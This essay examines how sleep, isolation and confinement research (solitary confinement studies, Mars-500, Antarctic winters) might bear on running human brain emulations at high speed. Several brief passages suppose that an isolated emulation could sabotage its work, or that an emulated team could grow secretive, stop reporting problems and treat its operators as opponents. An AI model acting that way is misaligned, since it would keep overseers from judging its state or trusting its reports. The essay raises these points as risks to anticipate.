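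Sleep also helps memories last. During deep sleep the hippocampus replays some of the day's patterns of activity, which seems to help the cortex store them. An emulation would inherit this need because it would learn the way the original brain does. Without sleep, it might remember a conversation for the rest of the day but not the following week. Delaying sleep may do limited harm, since *Recovery sleep after total sleep deprivation* (2025) reports that sleep after deprivation still preserved neutral memories and strengthened emotional ones.

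In 2013 Maiken Nedergaard's team reported that fluid washes waste out of a mouse's brain faster during sleep, but in 2024 a team in London found the opposite. This disagreement doesn't matter for an emulation, because simulated neurons produce no waste unless someone programs them to.

A brain uses less fuel during sleep, but an emulation would not need sleep to save energy because it runs on mains electricity. Rats die after about three weeks without sleep, perhaps because they can no longer keep their bodies warm. An emulation would face that danger only if its virtual body modelled body temperature and the effects of losing heat.

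Builders would still have to be careful with adenosine, a by-product of brain activity that builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. Caffeine works by blocking its receptors. If the builders fixed adenosine at its morning level, the emulation might never feel sleepy, even though its synapses would still need scaling back and its memories storing.

### Mental fatigue

People get tired of hard thinking well before bedtime, and researchers disagree about why. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues in Paris gave 40 people either easy or difficult mental tasks for more than six hours. Those with the difficult tasks ended the day with more glutamate, a chemical messenger, in part of the frontal cortex. They also became more likely to choose small rewards that came quickly and took little effort. Wiehler's team suggested that the brain resists further effort because it has to limit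 glutamate. If so, an emulation's builders could prevent this fatigue by leaving out the glutamate build-up.

On a rival theory, fatigue signals that something else would now be a better use of the brain's attention. An emulation would inherit this kind of fatigue, because it comes from how the person weighs one activity against another. Removing it would change the emulation's motives, so an emulated mathematician who never got tired of a problem might keep working on it even if it was hopeless.

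### Running an emulation without a break

The most faithful option is to simulate sleep. Sleep takes up about a third of the emulation's time, but at a speed factor of 1,000 a full night lasts only 29 seconds outside. Modeling sleep accurately would be harder. The builders would need working versions of the deep brain structures that control sleep and of the chemical changes it brings, as well as long recordings of sleeping brains to check the result against.

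If the model was poor, the emulation might lie still with its eyes closed all night and get little benefit. Its builders could test for this by keeping it awake for a night and watching how it slept afterwards. Gulevich and colleagues found that Gardner had much more REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams) than usual on his recovery nights. His deepest sleep increased too, but by no more than in people who had been awake for 100 hours. A faithful emulation should recover as the original person did in a sleep laboratory before the scan.

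Engineers might try to save time by skipping the emulation's sleep and multiplying the strength of every synapse by 0.82. This would also shrink the large synapses that real sleep does not shrink. After ten skipped nights, a large synapse that daytime activity had not strengthened again would have about 14% (0.82<sup>10</sup>) of its original strength. The emulation might stay alert while it lost its oldest memories, so its builders would have to ask about its childhood to find the fault.

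Leaving out plasticity removes the need to rescale synapses and store memories, but the emulation can't learn anything lasting. That might be acceptable for an hour-long task, such as checking a contract. Any failure would be obvious, because the emulation would lose track of its work or ask the same question twice. The builders would also have to stop its adenosine buildup and body clock, or it would keep getting sleepier with no way to recover.

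Operators could instead keep restarting the emulation from a rested snapshot, but it would lose everything it had learned since the snapshot was saved. If it was already short of sleep at that point, it would start every day equally impaired, and nobody would see a decline.

A simple reaction-time test would be a useful check on an emulation that keeps learning. For ten subjective minutes, the emulation presses a button whenever a light appears, and the software counts responses slower than half a second. The test doesn't depend on the emulation's opinion of how it is doing. The builders can compare the count with the original person's results when rested and after a night awake. At a speed factor of 1,000, the test takes 0.6 seconds of real time.

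## Prisoners in long-term solitary confinement

An emulation running at high speed could spend years alone between human visits. The closest human cases are prisoners in solitary confinement, who usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell and see almost nobody except guards. Much of the evidence about them comes from lawsuits.

### What isolated prisoners report

In August 1979, officers at Walpole, a maximum-security prison in Massachusetts, closed the solid steel outer doors of its isolation cells. They also took away radios, televisions and every book except the Bible. Fifteen prisoners sued, and two psychiatrists interviewed 14 of them for about half an hour each. The prisoners interviewed had spent a median of two months in isolation. *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (Grassian, 1983) reports that 11 had become painfully sensitive to ordinary noises and smells, and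 ten had intense anxiety. Seven heard whispers, saw the walls waver or had other distorted perceptions. Six had paranoid ideas, and six were frightened by violent fantasies about the guards, which they couldn't stop.

These symptoms faded quickly during breaks from solitary confinement. Massachusetts law required a break of at least 24 hours every 15 days, and all 14 prisoners said they felt much better during these breaks, usually within a few hours.

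The interviews are weak evidence of how common such symptoms are. All the men were suing the prison, there was no comparison group, and the psychiatrists kept pressing those who at first said that solitary didn't bother them. Grassian thought these men were hiding weakness from the guards outside the door. That is plausible, but repeated questioning can also lead people to report symptoms they don't have. *Revisiting the Walpole Prison Solitary Confinement Study* (Labrecque, Gendreau and colleagues, 2020) found that 81% of the articles citing Grassian's work did not discuss its limitations.

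In 1993, Craig Haney, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and his team instead interviewed a random sample of 100 men in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a new high-security prison in California. *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (Haney, 2003) reports that 41% had hallucinations, compared with about 2% in a survey of the general public. *Expert Report of Craig Haney* (Haney, 2015) adds interviews from 2014 with another random sample, drawn from men who had spent at least ten years in the unit.

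| Symptom | 1993: about three years or less in the unit (100 men) | 2014: ten years or more (41 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 91% | 83% |
| Confused thinking | 84% | 98% |
| Social withdrawal | 83% | 88% |
| Chronic depression | 77% | 73% |
| Emotional flatness | 73% | 78% |
| Violent fantasies | 61% | 37% |
| Hallucinations | 41% | 37% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 27% | 2% |

Most symptoms were about as common after ten years as after three. This suggests that the harm levels off within the first few years, but also that people don't get used to isolation. The comparison is rough because the two groups were made up of different men and the unit had changed. In 1993 guards and prisoners were often in violent conflict. By 2014 a court order kept mentally ill prisoners out, which may help to explain why so few of the men had suicidal thoughts.

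Haney was an expert witness for the prisoners in both lawsuits. His later work included a better comparison group of 25 men who had spent at least ten years in the prison system and lived in Pelican Bay's ordinary units. The New York Times reported in 2015 that 4% of this group felt close to a breakdown, compared with 63% of the isolated men, and that 36% felt emotionally flat, compared with 78% of the isolated men.

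### The Colorado study

In 2003 Haney wrote that every published study of involuntary isolation lasting more than ten days had found psychological harm. But a Canadian study that followed prisoners for 60 days had found little harm, though many prisoners refused to take part or dropped out. The results of a later, larger study surprised even the researchers who ran it.

*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) followed about 270 men in Colorado prisons for a year. Most had just had a hearing that could send them to isolation. Some were sent there and others returned to ordinary prisons, so the two groups were reasonably comparable. The researchers divided each group into men with and without a diagnosed mental illness, and added a fifth group from a psychiatric prison. About every three months, the men filled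 in questionnaires on anxiety, depression, hostility, psychosis and other problems.

All five groups improved a little at first and then stayed about the same. Only 7% of the men got worse, while 20% improved. The team had expected the isolated men to get worse. These men had many of the symptoms Grassian had described, but they already had them at the start, and so did most of the comparison groups. Withdrawal was the only measure to worsen, and it did so among men without mental illness both in isolation and in ordinary prisons.

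Grassian (2010) argued in *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* that the questionnaires were worthless. Prisoners have good reason to hide weakness, and the researchers had told these men the study was about how they were adjusting to prison. A man hoping for parole would be unwise to admit he was adjusting badly. The psychiatrist Terry Kupers, quoted in *Supermax hell on earth or not so bad* (2011), called the study's conclusions "almost entirely erroneous". He and Grassian also objected that nobody had interviewed the men about their symptoms.

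One of the Colorado researchers replied in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017) that the prisoners had reported far more distress than the general public does, so they can't have been hiding all of it. The researcher added that interviews also depend on what people choose to report, and give the interviewer more influence over the answers. The researcher conceded that ratings by guards and clinicians had added little, and that the team should have examined the men's mental health records more thoroughly. The researchers have the stronger argument on the main point. If a man always understates his distress by the same amount, his answers will still show a decline when he gets worse, so concealment could hide the harm only if the men concealed more as the year went on.

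Grassian's other objection concerned crises such as self-harm and psychotic episodes. Prison files recorded 37 among 59 mentally ill men in isolation and three among 33 in ordinary prisons. He calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times. But his calculation treats every crisis as independent. Human Rights Watch's *What Should We Think about the Study on the Psychological Impact* (2011) reports that one man had a third of the self-harm crises and one had half of the psychotic episodes. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) counts men instead of crises. Ten of the mentally ill men in isolation (20%) had a self-harm crisis, compared with two (8%) in ordinary prisons. With so few men, that difference could easily be due to chance.

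The timing of the first test is a more serious problem. By then the men had spent an average of 30 days in some form of isolation. One of the Walpole prisoners had been isolated for only 11 days when the psychiatrists saw him, so the Colorado team may have missed the period when people deteriorate fastest.

Conditions in Colorado were also milder than at Walpole or Pelican Bay. The cells had windows, most prisoners had a television or radio, and good behaviour earned more privileges and usually a way out of isolation. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Study Raises Questions About Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2012), even new arrivals could have a 20-minute phone call and a visit each month. The Colorado researchers warned against applying their results to harsher prisons. Their study is good evidence that a year of isolation with some human contact, activities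 and a prospect of release does not make most troubled men worse.

### How large the effects are

Robert Morgan and colleagues pooled the research on one form of solitary confinement in 2016. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Morgan's team found isolation worsened anxiety by 0.39 standard deviations and general health by 0.61, but had no clear effect on mood, psychosis, thinking or self-harm. Luigi and colleagues object that between 48% and 67% of the effect sizes for psychological symptoms came from the Colorado study alone.

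Their own analysis pooled five studies of 4,517 prisoners and gave the Colorado study less influence. Isolated prisoners' overall symptoms were worse by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the differences in mood, psychotic symptoms and hostility were slightly smaller. If scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner has worse symptoms than about 67% of prisoners who weren't isolated, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

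Average effects can hide severe harm to a minority of prisoners. Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014) studied self-harm in New York City's jails over three years. Only about 7% of jail stays included any solitary confinement, but these stays accounted for just over half of all acts of self-harm. Luigi and colleagues report that, after adjustment for age, mental illness and other factors, prisoners in solitary were 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves. Giguère and colleagues report an odds ratio of about 10 from the same study. By either figure, solitary is linked far more strongly to self-harm than to ordinary symptoms.

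Some of this self-harm is an attempt to get out of solitary. One prisoner Grassian described began cutting his wrists as soon as he arrived, because he thought nothing else would get him out. Someone who does this badly wants to leave but may still be sane. An emulation might likewise damage its work or ask its operators to delete it because it had found no other way to end its isolation.

### Isolation, punishment and control

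None of these studies can show how much of the harm comes from being alone. Some prisoners were ill beforehand. Giguère and colleagues found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of being sent to disciplinary isolation. But Luigi and colleagues found a slightly larger effect of isolation (0.51) when they left out a study made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners, so earlier illness is unlikely to explain all of the harm.

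Punishment seems to matter too. Holly Miller compared ten prisoners in disciplinary isolation, ten in administrative isolation and ten in ordinary units, and found the most distress in the disciplinary group. In a Louisiana survey that Giguère and colleagues describe, self-harm was about twice as likely in disciplinary isolation as in administrative or protective isolation. Isolation alone can't explain that difference, but punished prisoners may be more troubled to begin with, and disciplinary units often have harsher rules.

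Prisoners also can't leave when they want to, and may not know when they will get out. The best evidence on how much choice matters comes from people who isolated themselves.

In 1972 the French cave explorer Michel Siffre spent about six months alone in a cave in Texas to study the body's sense of time. He had food, books, music and a telephone line to his team on the surface, but he became deeply depressed and his memory deteriorated. He thought about killing himself and making it look like an accident. He also tried to befriend a mouse, but unintentionally killed it while trapping it and was desolate.

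Beatriz Flamini, a Spanish climber, had a very different experience. She came out of a cave near Granada in April 2023 after 500 days alone, about a week of which she spent in a tent on the surface. Her team left supplies for her without speaking to her, and she had a panic button. She read, knitted and exercised. She reported hearing things that weren't there, but said she had not wanted to leave, and guessed that only 160 or 170 days had passed.

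Another example is the Golden Globe, a race in 1968 and 1969 to sail alone around the world without stopping. Robin Knox-Johnston won after 312 days, and a psychiatrist who examined him before and after the voyage found him "distressingly normal" both times. Donald Crowhurst, who had faked his position and faced ruin if anyone found out, filled his logbook with delusional philosophy and probably drowned himself after about eight months. Bernard Moitessier had a good chance of the fastest time, but quit the race and sailed on to Tahiti, writing that he was happy at sea.

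People who volunteer for long isolation are unusual, and we can't estimate from these few cases how often isolation does harm. The cases do show that a person can live alone for a year or more and stay sane. They also show that isolation can do harm even when it is voluntary, since Siffre chose the cave and could have ended the experiment.

### Craving company

Even a short period alone makes people want company. In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 40 healthy adults spend ten hours alone in a room without phones or novels, and go without food for ten hours on another day. After the time alone, pictures of people enjoying each other's company activated a part of the midbrain involved in wanting. Pictures of food had a similar effect after the fast.

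*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* describes a later laboratory experiment with about 30 people. Going without food affected hunger almost twice as much as being alone affected loneliness, but both loneliness and the desire for contact kept rising with each hour of isolation.

An emulation would inherit this craving along with the midbrain. At a speed factor of 1,000, it could experience the ten hours of isolation in Tomova's study in 36 seconds of clock time. Its builders might be tempted to weaken the craving, but an emulation that never missed anyone would have less reason to care what people thought of its work or what happened to them.

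Long isolation may weaken the craving for company. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* notes that the midbrain response was smaller in those of Tomova's volunteers who were already chronically lonely. They may always have been less interested in company, so this doesn't prove that loneliness caused the smaller response, but it fits what long-term prisoners describe.

### Breakdown or value drift?

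In 2013, Haney re-interviewed seven men from his 1993 sample. Several had withdrawn even from the little contact they were allowed. One refused phone calls so that thoughts of his family would not distract him. Another had once been "a people person" but now mostly wanted others to leave him alone, and no longer felt close to his relatives or old friends. A third said he used to trust people but now distrusted everyone because of how he had seen officers treat prisoners.

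Some of these changes last after the isolation ends. Grassian says in *Declaration of Dr. Stuart Grassian* (1993) that many acute symptoms are likely to subside, but prisoners often find it harder to adapt to the wider prison, even if they never became mentally ill. After a 2015 legal settlement moved most of Pelican Bay's long-term isolated prisoners to ordinary units, a Stanford University team interviewed some of them. The men described emotional numbness, anxiety around other people and difficulty rebuilding relationships. Luigi and colleagues cite a study of about 229,000 former prisoners in North Carolina, in which those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to kill themselves within a year of release. The study took account of earlier mental health treatment, but other differences between the groups could still explain the result.

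The panic, confusion and hallucinations that Grassian described are forms of breakdown, and they usually pass once the prisoner has company again. Withdrawal is harder to classify. The man who refused phone calls still loved his family but avoided them because thinking about them hurt. The man who no longer felt close to anyone is a better example of value drift, though depression can have the same effect. Haney says the men were deeply pained by what they had lost. Someone whose values had changed completely would not mind the loss, so these men still wanted to be people who cared about others.

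Prisoners' distrust at Pelican Bay may have been a reasonable conclusion from years of bad treatment, rather than breakdown or drift. An emulation with honest operators would have less reason to distrust them. If it began to see plots in harmless delays, its distrust would be closer to the paranoia Grassian described.

Isolation doesn't always weaken a person's commitments. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in nearly continuous solitary confinement in Louisiana and came out in 2016 still committed to the political principles he had adopted as a young Black Panther. He credited those principles with keeping him sane. He could talk to men in nearby cells, though, and taught one of them to read. No study has measured the moral or political values of prisoners before and after long isolation, so nobody knows how typical he was.

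Moitessier may be a more worrying example than Crowhurst for a project that relies on an emulation to do the job it was recruited for. Anyone who read Crowhurst's last log entries could tell that something was wrong, whereas Moitessier was content and made sense but no longer wanted to finish the race.

### An emulation run alone

An isolated emulation would lack company, as the prisoners did, but would not necessarily be treated as harshly, and its builders could choose to emulate someone with no history of mental illness. The danger to emulations may therefore be lower than the prison figures suggest.

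Like a prisoner, an emulation couldn't leave, but by default it would have even less control because its operators could stop it at any moment. If they gave it a way to pause itself, it could send a message, pause until somebody answered and experience the reply as immediate. This would remove much of the waiting, but an emulation that paused every time it felt lonely might get little work done.

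It could also slow down to human speed for conversations. If it spends a fraction f of its subjective time talking to people at normal speed and the rest at a speed factor of s, then

overall speed factor = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

If s is 1,000, one hour of conversation per subjective day reduces the overall speed factor to about 23, and one hour per subjective week reduces it to about 144. Regular human company would therefore remove most of the benefit of running the emulation fast, and a manager with a deadline would be tempted to cut the visits.

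Providing company at the emulation's own speed would take fewer resources. The company could be other emulations, though small groups have their own problems. It could also be a language model, if the model could produce about 2,500 words per second of clock time, 1,000 times ordinary talking speed. Nobody has tested whether a person can stay well for years with only a language model for company.

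An emulation kept alone at a speed factor of 1,000 would live through Flamini's 500 days in 12 hours and the ten years of Haney's second group in less than four days. If its symptoms levelled off, as they seem to have at Pelican Bay, its operators might see a bad first day followed by calm. That calm would not show that the emulation had recovered. A record of how often it starts conversations, and with whom, would help show whether it had adjusted to being alone or had stopped wanting company.

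## Mars-500 and Antarctic winters: small groups cut off from society

An emulation with kind operators and a busy office around it could still be very isolated, because people would take so long to answer it. The table shows how long some everyday delays would last for it.

| Delay outside | Speed factor of 10 | Speed factor of 100 | Speed factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds to answer a question | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
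| One-hour lunch | 10 hours | 4.2 days | 42 days |
| Office closed for eight hours | 3.3 days | 33 days | 333 days |
| Office closed from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 6.3 days | 63 days | 625 days |
| Two-week holiday | 140 days | 3.8 years | 38 years |

A signal takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, according to *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, so an answer from Mars arrives 8 to 48 minutes after the question. An emulation running at about 50 to 290 times human speed would experience the same delay if a person in the next room took ten seconds to reply. At 1,000 times human speed, those ten seconds would last nearly three hours for the emulation.

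Watching people wouldn't help much either. At a speed factor of 1,000, a pedestrian moves about a millimetre and a half per subjective second, and a friend's newborn takes 18,000 subjective years to grow up.

The obvious remedy for this isolation is company that runs at the same speed. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed and to settle into speed classes about a factor of eight apart. Members of the same class could talk normally, but for them a ten-second answer from someone one class slower would take 80 seconds, and from someone two classes slower, nearly 11 minutes.

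Fast emulations also have to stay physically close. Hanson says that they can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals between them take less time than a person needs to react. At 1,000 times human speed, this means staying within about 15 kilometres of each other, a distance light travels and returns in 0.1 milliseconds, or a tenth of a second of subjective time. At 8,000 times human speed, the limit is under two kilometres.

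A single data centre easily meets that limit, so fast emulations would at first be short of other fast minds. Hanson argued in *Extropy* (1994), a futurist magazine, that early uploads would mostly work with ordinary people, and that very high speeds might not be worth the cost until there were enough uploads to form fast communities. But a project that wanted years of research done in days would not wait for such communities to form, and its emulations would have only each other. Even in the crowded economy of *The Age of Em*, many teams start together, retire together and mostly socialise among themselves. The nearest human equivalent is a small crew that lives and works together and can't go out.

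### Mars-500

On 3 June 2010, six men entered a sealed set of chambers at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, and they came out 520 days later. Russia had chosen three of them, the European Space Agency two and China one. They were 32 years old on average and had trained together. The chambers had a volume of 550 cubic metres, similar to that of a large house.

The men worked five days a week as if they were flying to Mars and back. They maintained the craft, exercised, dealt with staged emergencies and took part in many of the 91 experiments on board. About halfway through, three of them walked on a simulated Martian surface. From day 54 to day 470, messages to and from mission control took as long as they would on a real flight. Each man could have left at any time, but none did.

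*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of weekly questionnaires and reaction tests. The averages don't describe any of the men very well, although they look excellent, with a depression score of 2.2 out of 100.

| Crew member | Sleep | Mood and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| a | Slept at night but took longer and longer daytime naps | No depressive symptoms |
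| b | Lived on a day of almost 25 hours | No depressive symptoms |
| c | Normal | No depressive symptoms, but often tired |
| d | Normal, and the most active when awake | Almost no depressive symptoms |
| e | Rated his sleep as poor | Some depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks, and 51% of all reported conflicts |
| f | Worsening insomnia, about 6.5 hours of sleep a day | The most stressed and tired, and 34% of all reported conflicts |

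Crew member e had at least mild depression in only eight of 74 weeks. Only crew member f's alertness suffered, and he had 64% of the crew's lapses in the reaction tests. Crew members a and b kept unusual hours, so for a fifth of the mission they were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others were asleep. Basner and colleagues conclude that only c and d showed no sign of trouble.

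The crew's depression scores may understate their symptoms. The questionnaire asks about tiredness and changes in sleep, yet crew members a, b and c denied every symptom every week. The first two had clearly changed how they slept, and c rated himself almost as tired as the insomniac on a separate scale. Before the mission, e had scored lowest on a test of how much people try to make a good impression, so he may have been the most distressed member of the crew or just the most honest about his symptoms. An emulation project that picks the candidate who reports the fewest problems on questionnaires could select the one who is best at hiding them.

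Basner, Dinges and colleagues tracked the crew's activity with wrist monitors, which don't rely on honest self-reports. In *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep*, they found that the men gradually slowed down. In the last quarter of the mission, the men were active for about 1.1 hours less each day than in the first, and they slept and rested more. Their activity rose sharply in the final 20 days, although their workload had not increased. The mission's managers thought the men were excited about getting out. If the managers were right, much of the earlier sluggishness came from low motivation rather than poor health.

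Software could remove some of these problems. The chambers' artificial light was weak and contained little of the blue light that keeps the body clock on a 24-hour day, which may be why b's day lengthened. A virtual sun would probably fix that, as long as it rose once every subjective day. Conflicts with mission control would be harder to prevent, and the men reported 41 of those but only eight with each other.

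### Did the crew's values change?

Gro Sandal, a psychologist at the University of Bergen, also studied the Mars-500 crew. Once a month the men read short descriptions of people with different goals and rated how much each person resembled them. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) reports that the men came to care less about tradition, novelty and the welfare of people they saw often, which the study calls "benevolence", and more about making their own decisions. They also reported more tension over differences in benevolence, and Sandal and Bye think the crew became less close.

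This is some of the most direct evidence of value drift in isolated people, but it comes from six men. Sandal and Smith (2026), in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, later gave a similar questionnaire to 12 male astronauts before, during and after four to seven months on the station. The astronauts' benevolence fell until about the middle of the mission and then recovered. The published estimates imply a dip of very roughly a third of a point on a six-point scale. Interest in pleasure and power rose and then fell. About a week after landing, the astronauts' values were close to what they had been before launch, except that power still mattered more to them.

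The recovery could mean that the astronauts had only adjusted to their circumstances. Sandal and Smith point out that people often play down goals they currently can't pursue, which may help them cope. But the recovery began before the astronauts came home, and half the crew usually changed around the middle of each mission, so new crewmates may have contributed. An emulated team might not get new colleagues or a trip home.

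Isolation doesn't seem to change values in the same direction in every crew. Sandal, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, found that benevolence also fell in a 105-day rehearsal for Mars-500. They report the same decline in 12 space-station crew members, who are probably the same people as in the 2026 study. In *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation*, Ma, Sandal and colleagues describe a Chinese experiment in which a crew of four came to value benevolence more over 180 days, and power and concern for people in general less.

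For people outside the group, the more important value is concern for people in general, which the questionnaire calls universalism. It was the space-station astronauts' highest value and showed no clear change during their missions. That is mildly reassuring, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small decline. An emulated team's concern for humanity could change independently of how its members feel about each other. For example, they could become devoted to each other and lose interest in everyone else.

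A group can also fail to notice that it is changing, because its members compare themselves mainly with one another. Sandal's *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS* found that the Mars-500 men increasingly thought they shared most of their values. They were also very reluctant to express negative feelings to each other, and grew more reluctant towards the end, so some of this apparent agreement may have been unspoken disagreement. *Personal values and crew compatibility*, by Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, did not find the same convergence in the 105-day crew.

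### Crews and mission control

Researchers at the Moscow institute, including Vadim Gushin, have long studied what isolated crews tell people outside. *The dynamics of communicative interaction of the crew with outside parties* (1997) describes how such crews develop habits of "closing" (talking to fewer outsiders about fewer subjects) and "internal censorship" (holding back some of what they know).

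*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports that as the months of Mars-500 passed, the men told mission control about fewer of their needs and problems and made more decisions themselves. Neither side could check quickly what the other meant, so both began to act on assumptions, and mistrust grew. Mission control sometimes gave poor advice because it no longer understood the situation on board.

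The same team found a similar pattern in SIRIUS-19, a simulated Moon mission in which three women and three men spent 120 days in the Moscow chambers. In the first ten days, when the crew could phone mission control without delay, they made 320 calls lasting 11 hours in total. A five-minute delay then applied until the final ten days, when normal calls became possible again and the crew made only 34, lasting 77 minutes in total. These last calls had no delay to make them awkward, so the crew had either stopped needing mission control or lost the habit of talking to it.

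Supolkina and colleagues think the crew had largely learned to manage alone, although mental fatigue may also have contributed. This benign explanation would be even more plausible for fast emulations, since a team that has to wait 2.8 hours for every answer would be foolish to ask about small matters. But the team's human operators would see fewer questions and reported problems whether it was becoming more competent or more secretive.

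Nick Kanas, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, studied how space crews turn against mission control. *Psychosocial issues in space* describes how his team gave weekly questionnaires to 13 astronauts and cosmonauts and 58 mission-control staff during joint American and Russian missions to the space station Mir. The team found little sign that tension or team spirit changed during a mission, although they had expected both to change. They did find evidence of displacement, in which people who are tense with each other direct their anger at someone outside the group. Kanas told Spaceflight Now that astronauts may get angry with mission control instead of each other because they realise that a quarrel on board could endanger the mission.

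The Mars-500 crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. Displacement could explain this, but there are simpler explanations. Mission control gave the orders, and it is easier to admit to a quarrel with someone in another building than with someone you live with. The timing also suggests that some of the conflict was about work. Before the simulated landing, the men reported about three conflicts with mission control a month. They reported six in the month around the landing and one or two a month afterwards. The later decline may not mean that relations had improved, because the crew was also telling mission control less.

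An emulated team's operators would be a natural target for displaced anger. They would seem absurdly slow and usually out of date to the team, yet they would control its hardware. If the team came to see them as opponents, it might stop reporting the information they needed to judge whether it was well. *Cognitive Neuroscience in Space* gives a similar warning about real flights to Mars, where people on the ground could lose an accurate sense of what is happening on board. Space-station crews talk privately with a psychologist every week. At a speed factor of 1,000, appointments a week apart in clock time would be 19 subjective years apart for the team, and a psychologist would have to call every ten minutes, day and night, to match the astronauts' schedule.

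### Antarctic winters

Far more people have spent a winter in Antarctica than have taken part in simulated space missions. At many stations nobody can arrive or leave for months. In 2008, Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed the research on polar expeditions and found that people commonly slept badly, had trouble concentrating, felt low or irritable, and quarrelled. About 5% had symptoms serious enough for a psychiatric diagnosis.

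Palinkas and Suedfeld described three overlapping conditions. One is a mild winter depression linked to the lack of daylight. Another involves changes in thyroid hormones, partly in response to cold. An emulation with a sunny, warm virtual world and the right hormone levels should avoid both. The third, "winter-over syndrome", can include a trance-like blankness known as the Antarctic stare. It would be harder to prevent, because monotony and months with the same few people contribute to it.

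Many people also benefit from the experience and may come back more self-reliant and proud of having coped. In an earlier study, Palinkas compared 327 US Navy men who had wintered in Antarctica with about 2,400 who had passed the same screening but had not gone. The men who went had fewer hospital admissions in later years. The Navy did not choose them at random, but the shared screening makes it less likely that they were healthier to begin with.

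In 2019 Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported brain changes in nine people who had spent 14 months at a German Antarctic station. Part of the hippocampus had shrunk by about 7% compared with people who stayed at home, and those with more shrinkage tended to do worse on tests of spatial thinking and attention. Levels of a protein that helps neurons grow had also fallen and were still low six weeks after the expedition. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the study can't separate the effects of isolation from those of darkness or dull surroundings.

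An emulation with a fixed number of simulated neurons could not lose brain tissue in this way. It might still lose some of the abilities the tissue supports if it never had to navigate new places. A large, varied virtual landscape would be an easy precaution, but it would not provide new people to meet.

Isolated groups can change in ways that nobody intends. Jonathan Harrington and colleagues recorded the speech of 11 people before and during a winter at a British Antarctic station, and in 2019 they reported the first small signs of a shared accent. An accent is harmless, but this one began to form in a single season, among people who had a home society to rejoin. An emulated team could spend decades together with almost no news from home, and would develop its own jokes, habits and ideas of good behaviour.

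### Would an emulated team do as well?

NASA has begun its own year-long Mars simulations, called CHAPEA. In June 2023 four volunteers moved into a 3D-printed habitat in Houston, and all four stayed for the full 378 days. Another four entered on 19 October 2025 and are due to leave on 31 October 2026. These missions add to the evidence that carefully chosen people can live together in a small space for a year or more. But NASA screened the volunteers much as it screens astronauts, and they knew when they would leave.

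Screening explains only part of the good results. Space agencies had selected every man in Mars-500, and most still had trouble with sleep or mood. *Affective health and countermeasures in long-duration space exploration* also suggests that astronauts may hide symptoms because they fear losing the right to fly. An emulation project could probably select better by having candidates live in a sealed habitat with their future teammates for a few months before anyone is scanned. The problems in Mars-500 mostly appeared early and persisted, so a trial of that length should reveal a good deal about the candidates.

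Preparation and a shared goal seem to help as well. In an earlier Moscow experiment that Basner and colleagues describe, three crews who had not met or trained together used the same facility. One volunteer left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. The Mars-500 men had trained together and knew that people around the world were following them. This is only one comparison, and the crews differed in other ways, but it is a reason to let colleagues get to know each other as humans before they are emulated. A team working on something its members care about would also have a purpose, which a team copied to process insurance claims might lack.

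The end date may be the hardest advantage to reproduce for emulations. The Mars-500 crew became more active when the end was three weeks away, and the men were looking forward to going home. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that an emulation's useful career might last a subjective century. That is about 70 times as long as Mars-500 and far longer than any study of an isolated crew.

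Shorter missions would be easy to arrange, and an emulated team would have one advantage over astronauts. At a speed factor of 1,000, the team could complete a mission as long as Mars-500 between breakfast and dinner, then slow down to human speed and eat with friends who had seen them that morning. Four-hour dinners would reduce the overall speed factor only to about 760. It is unclear whether one evening every 17 months of subjective time would be enough to keep those friendships alive, since the friends would easily remember that morning's conversation, but the emulations would be trying to recall it more than a year later.

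## Depersonalization and the belief that the world is not real

The Mars-500 crew knew that the Martian surface outside their habitat was fake, but their bodies and crewmates were real. An emulation would know that everything it can see and touch, including its own hands, is software. That knowledge might make its life feel unreal, or lead it to care less about what happens. Psychiatrists know a good deal about feelings of unreality, but nobody has studied anyone who correctly believes their world is simulated.

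### What patients report

Depersonalization is a feeling of being detached from oneself, and derealization is a feeling that the world is unreal or dreamlike. When these feelings persist and cause distress, psychiatrists diagnose depersonalization-derealization disorder. *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions in Individuals With Depersonalization* describes patients who feel "like a robot", or as if they were observing their own perceptions from outside. They don't believe that they are robots, which distinguishes the disorder from psychosis.

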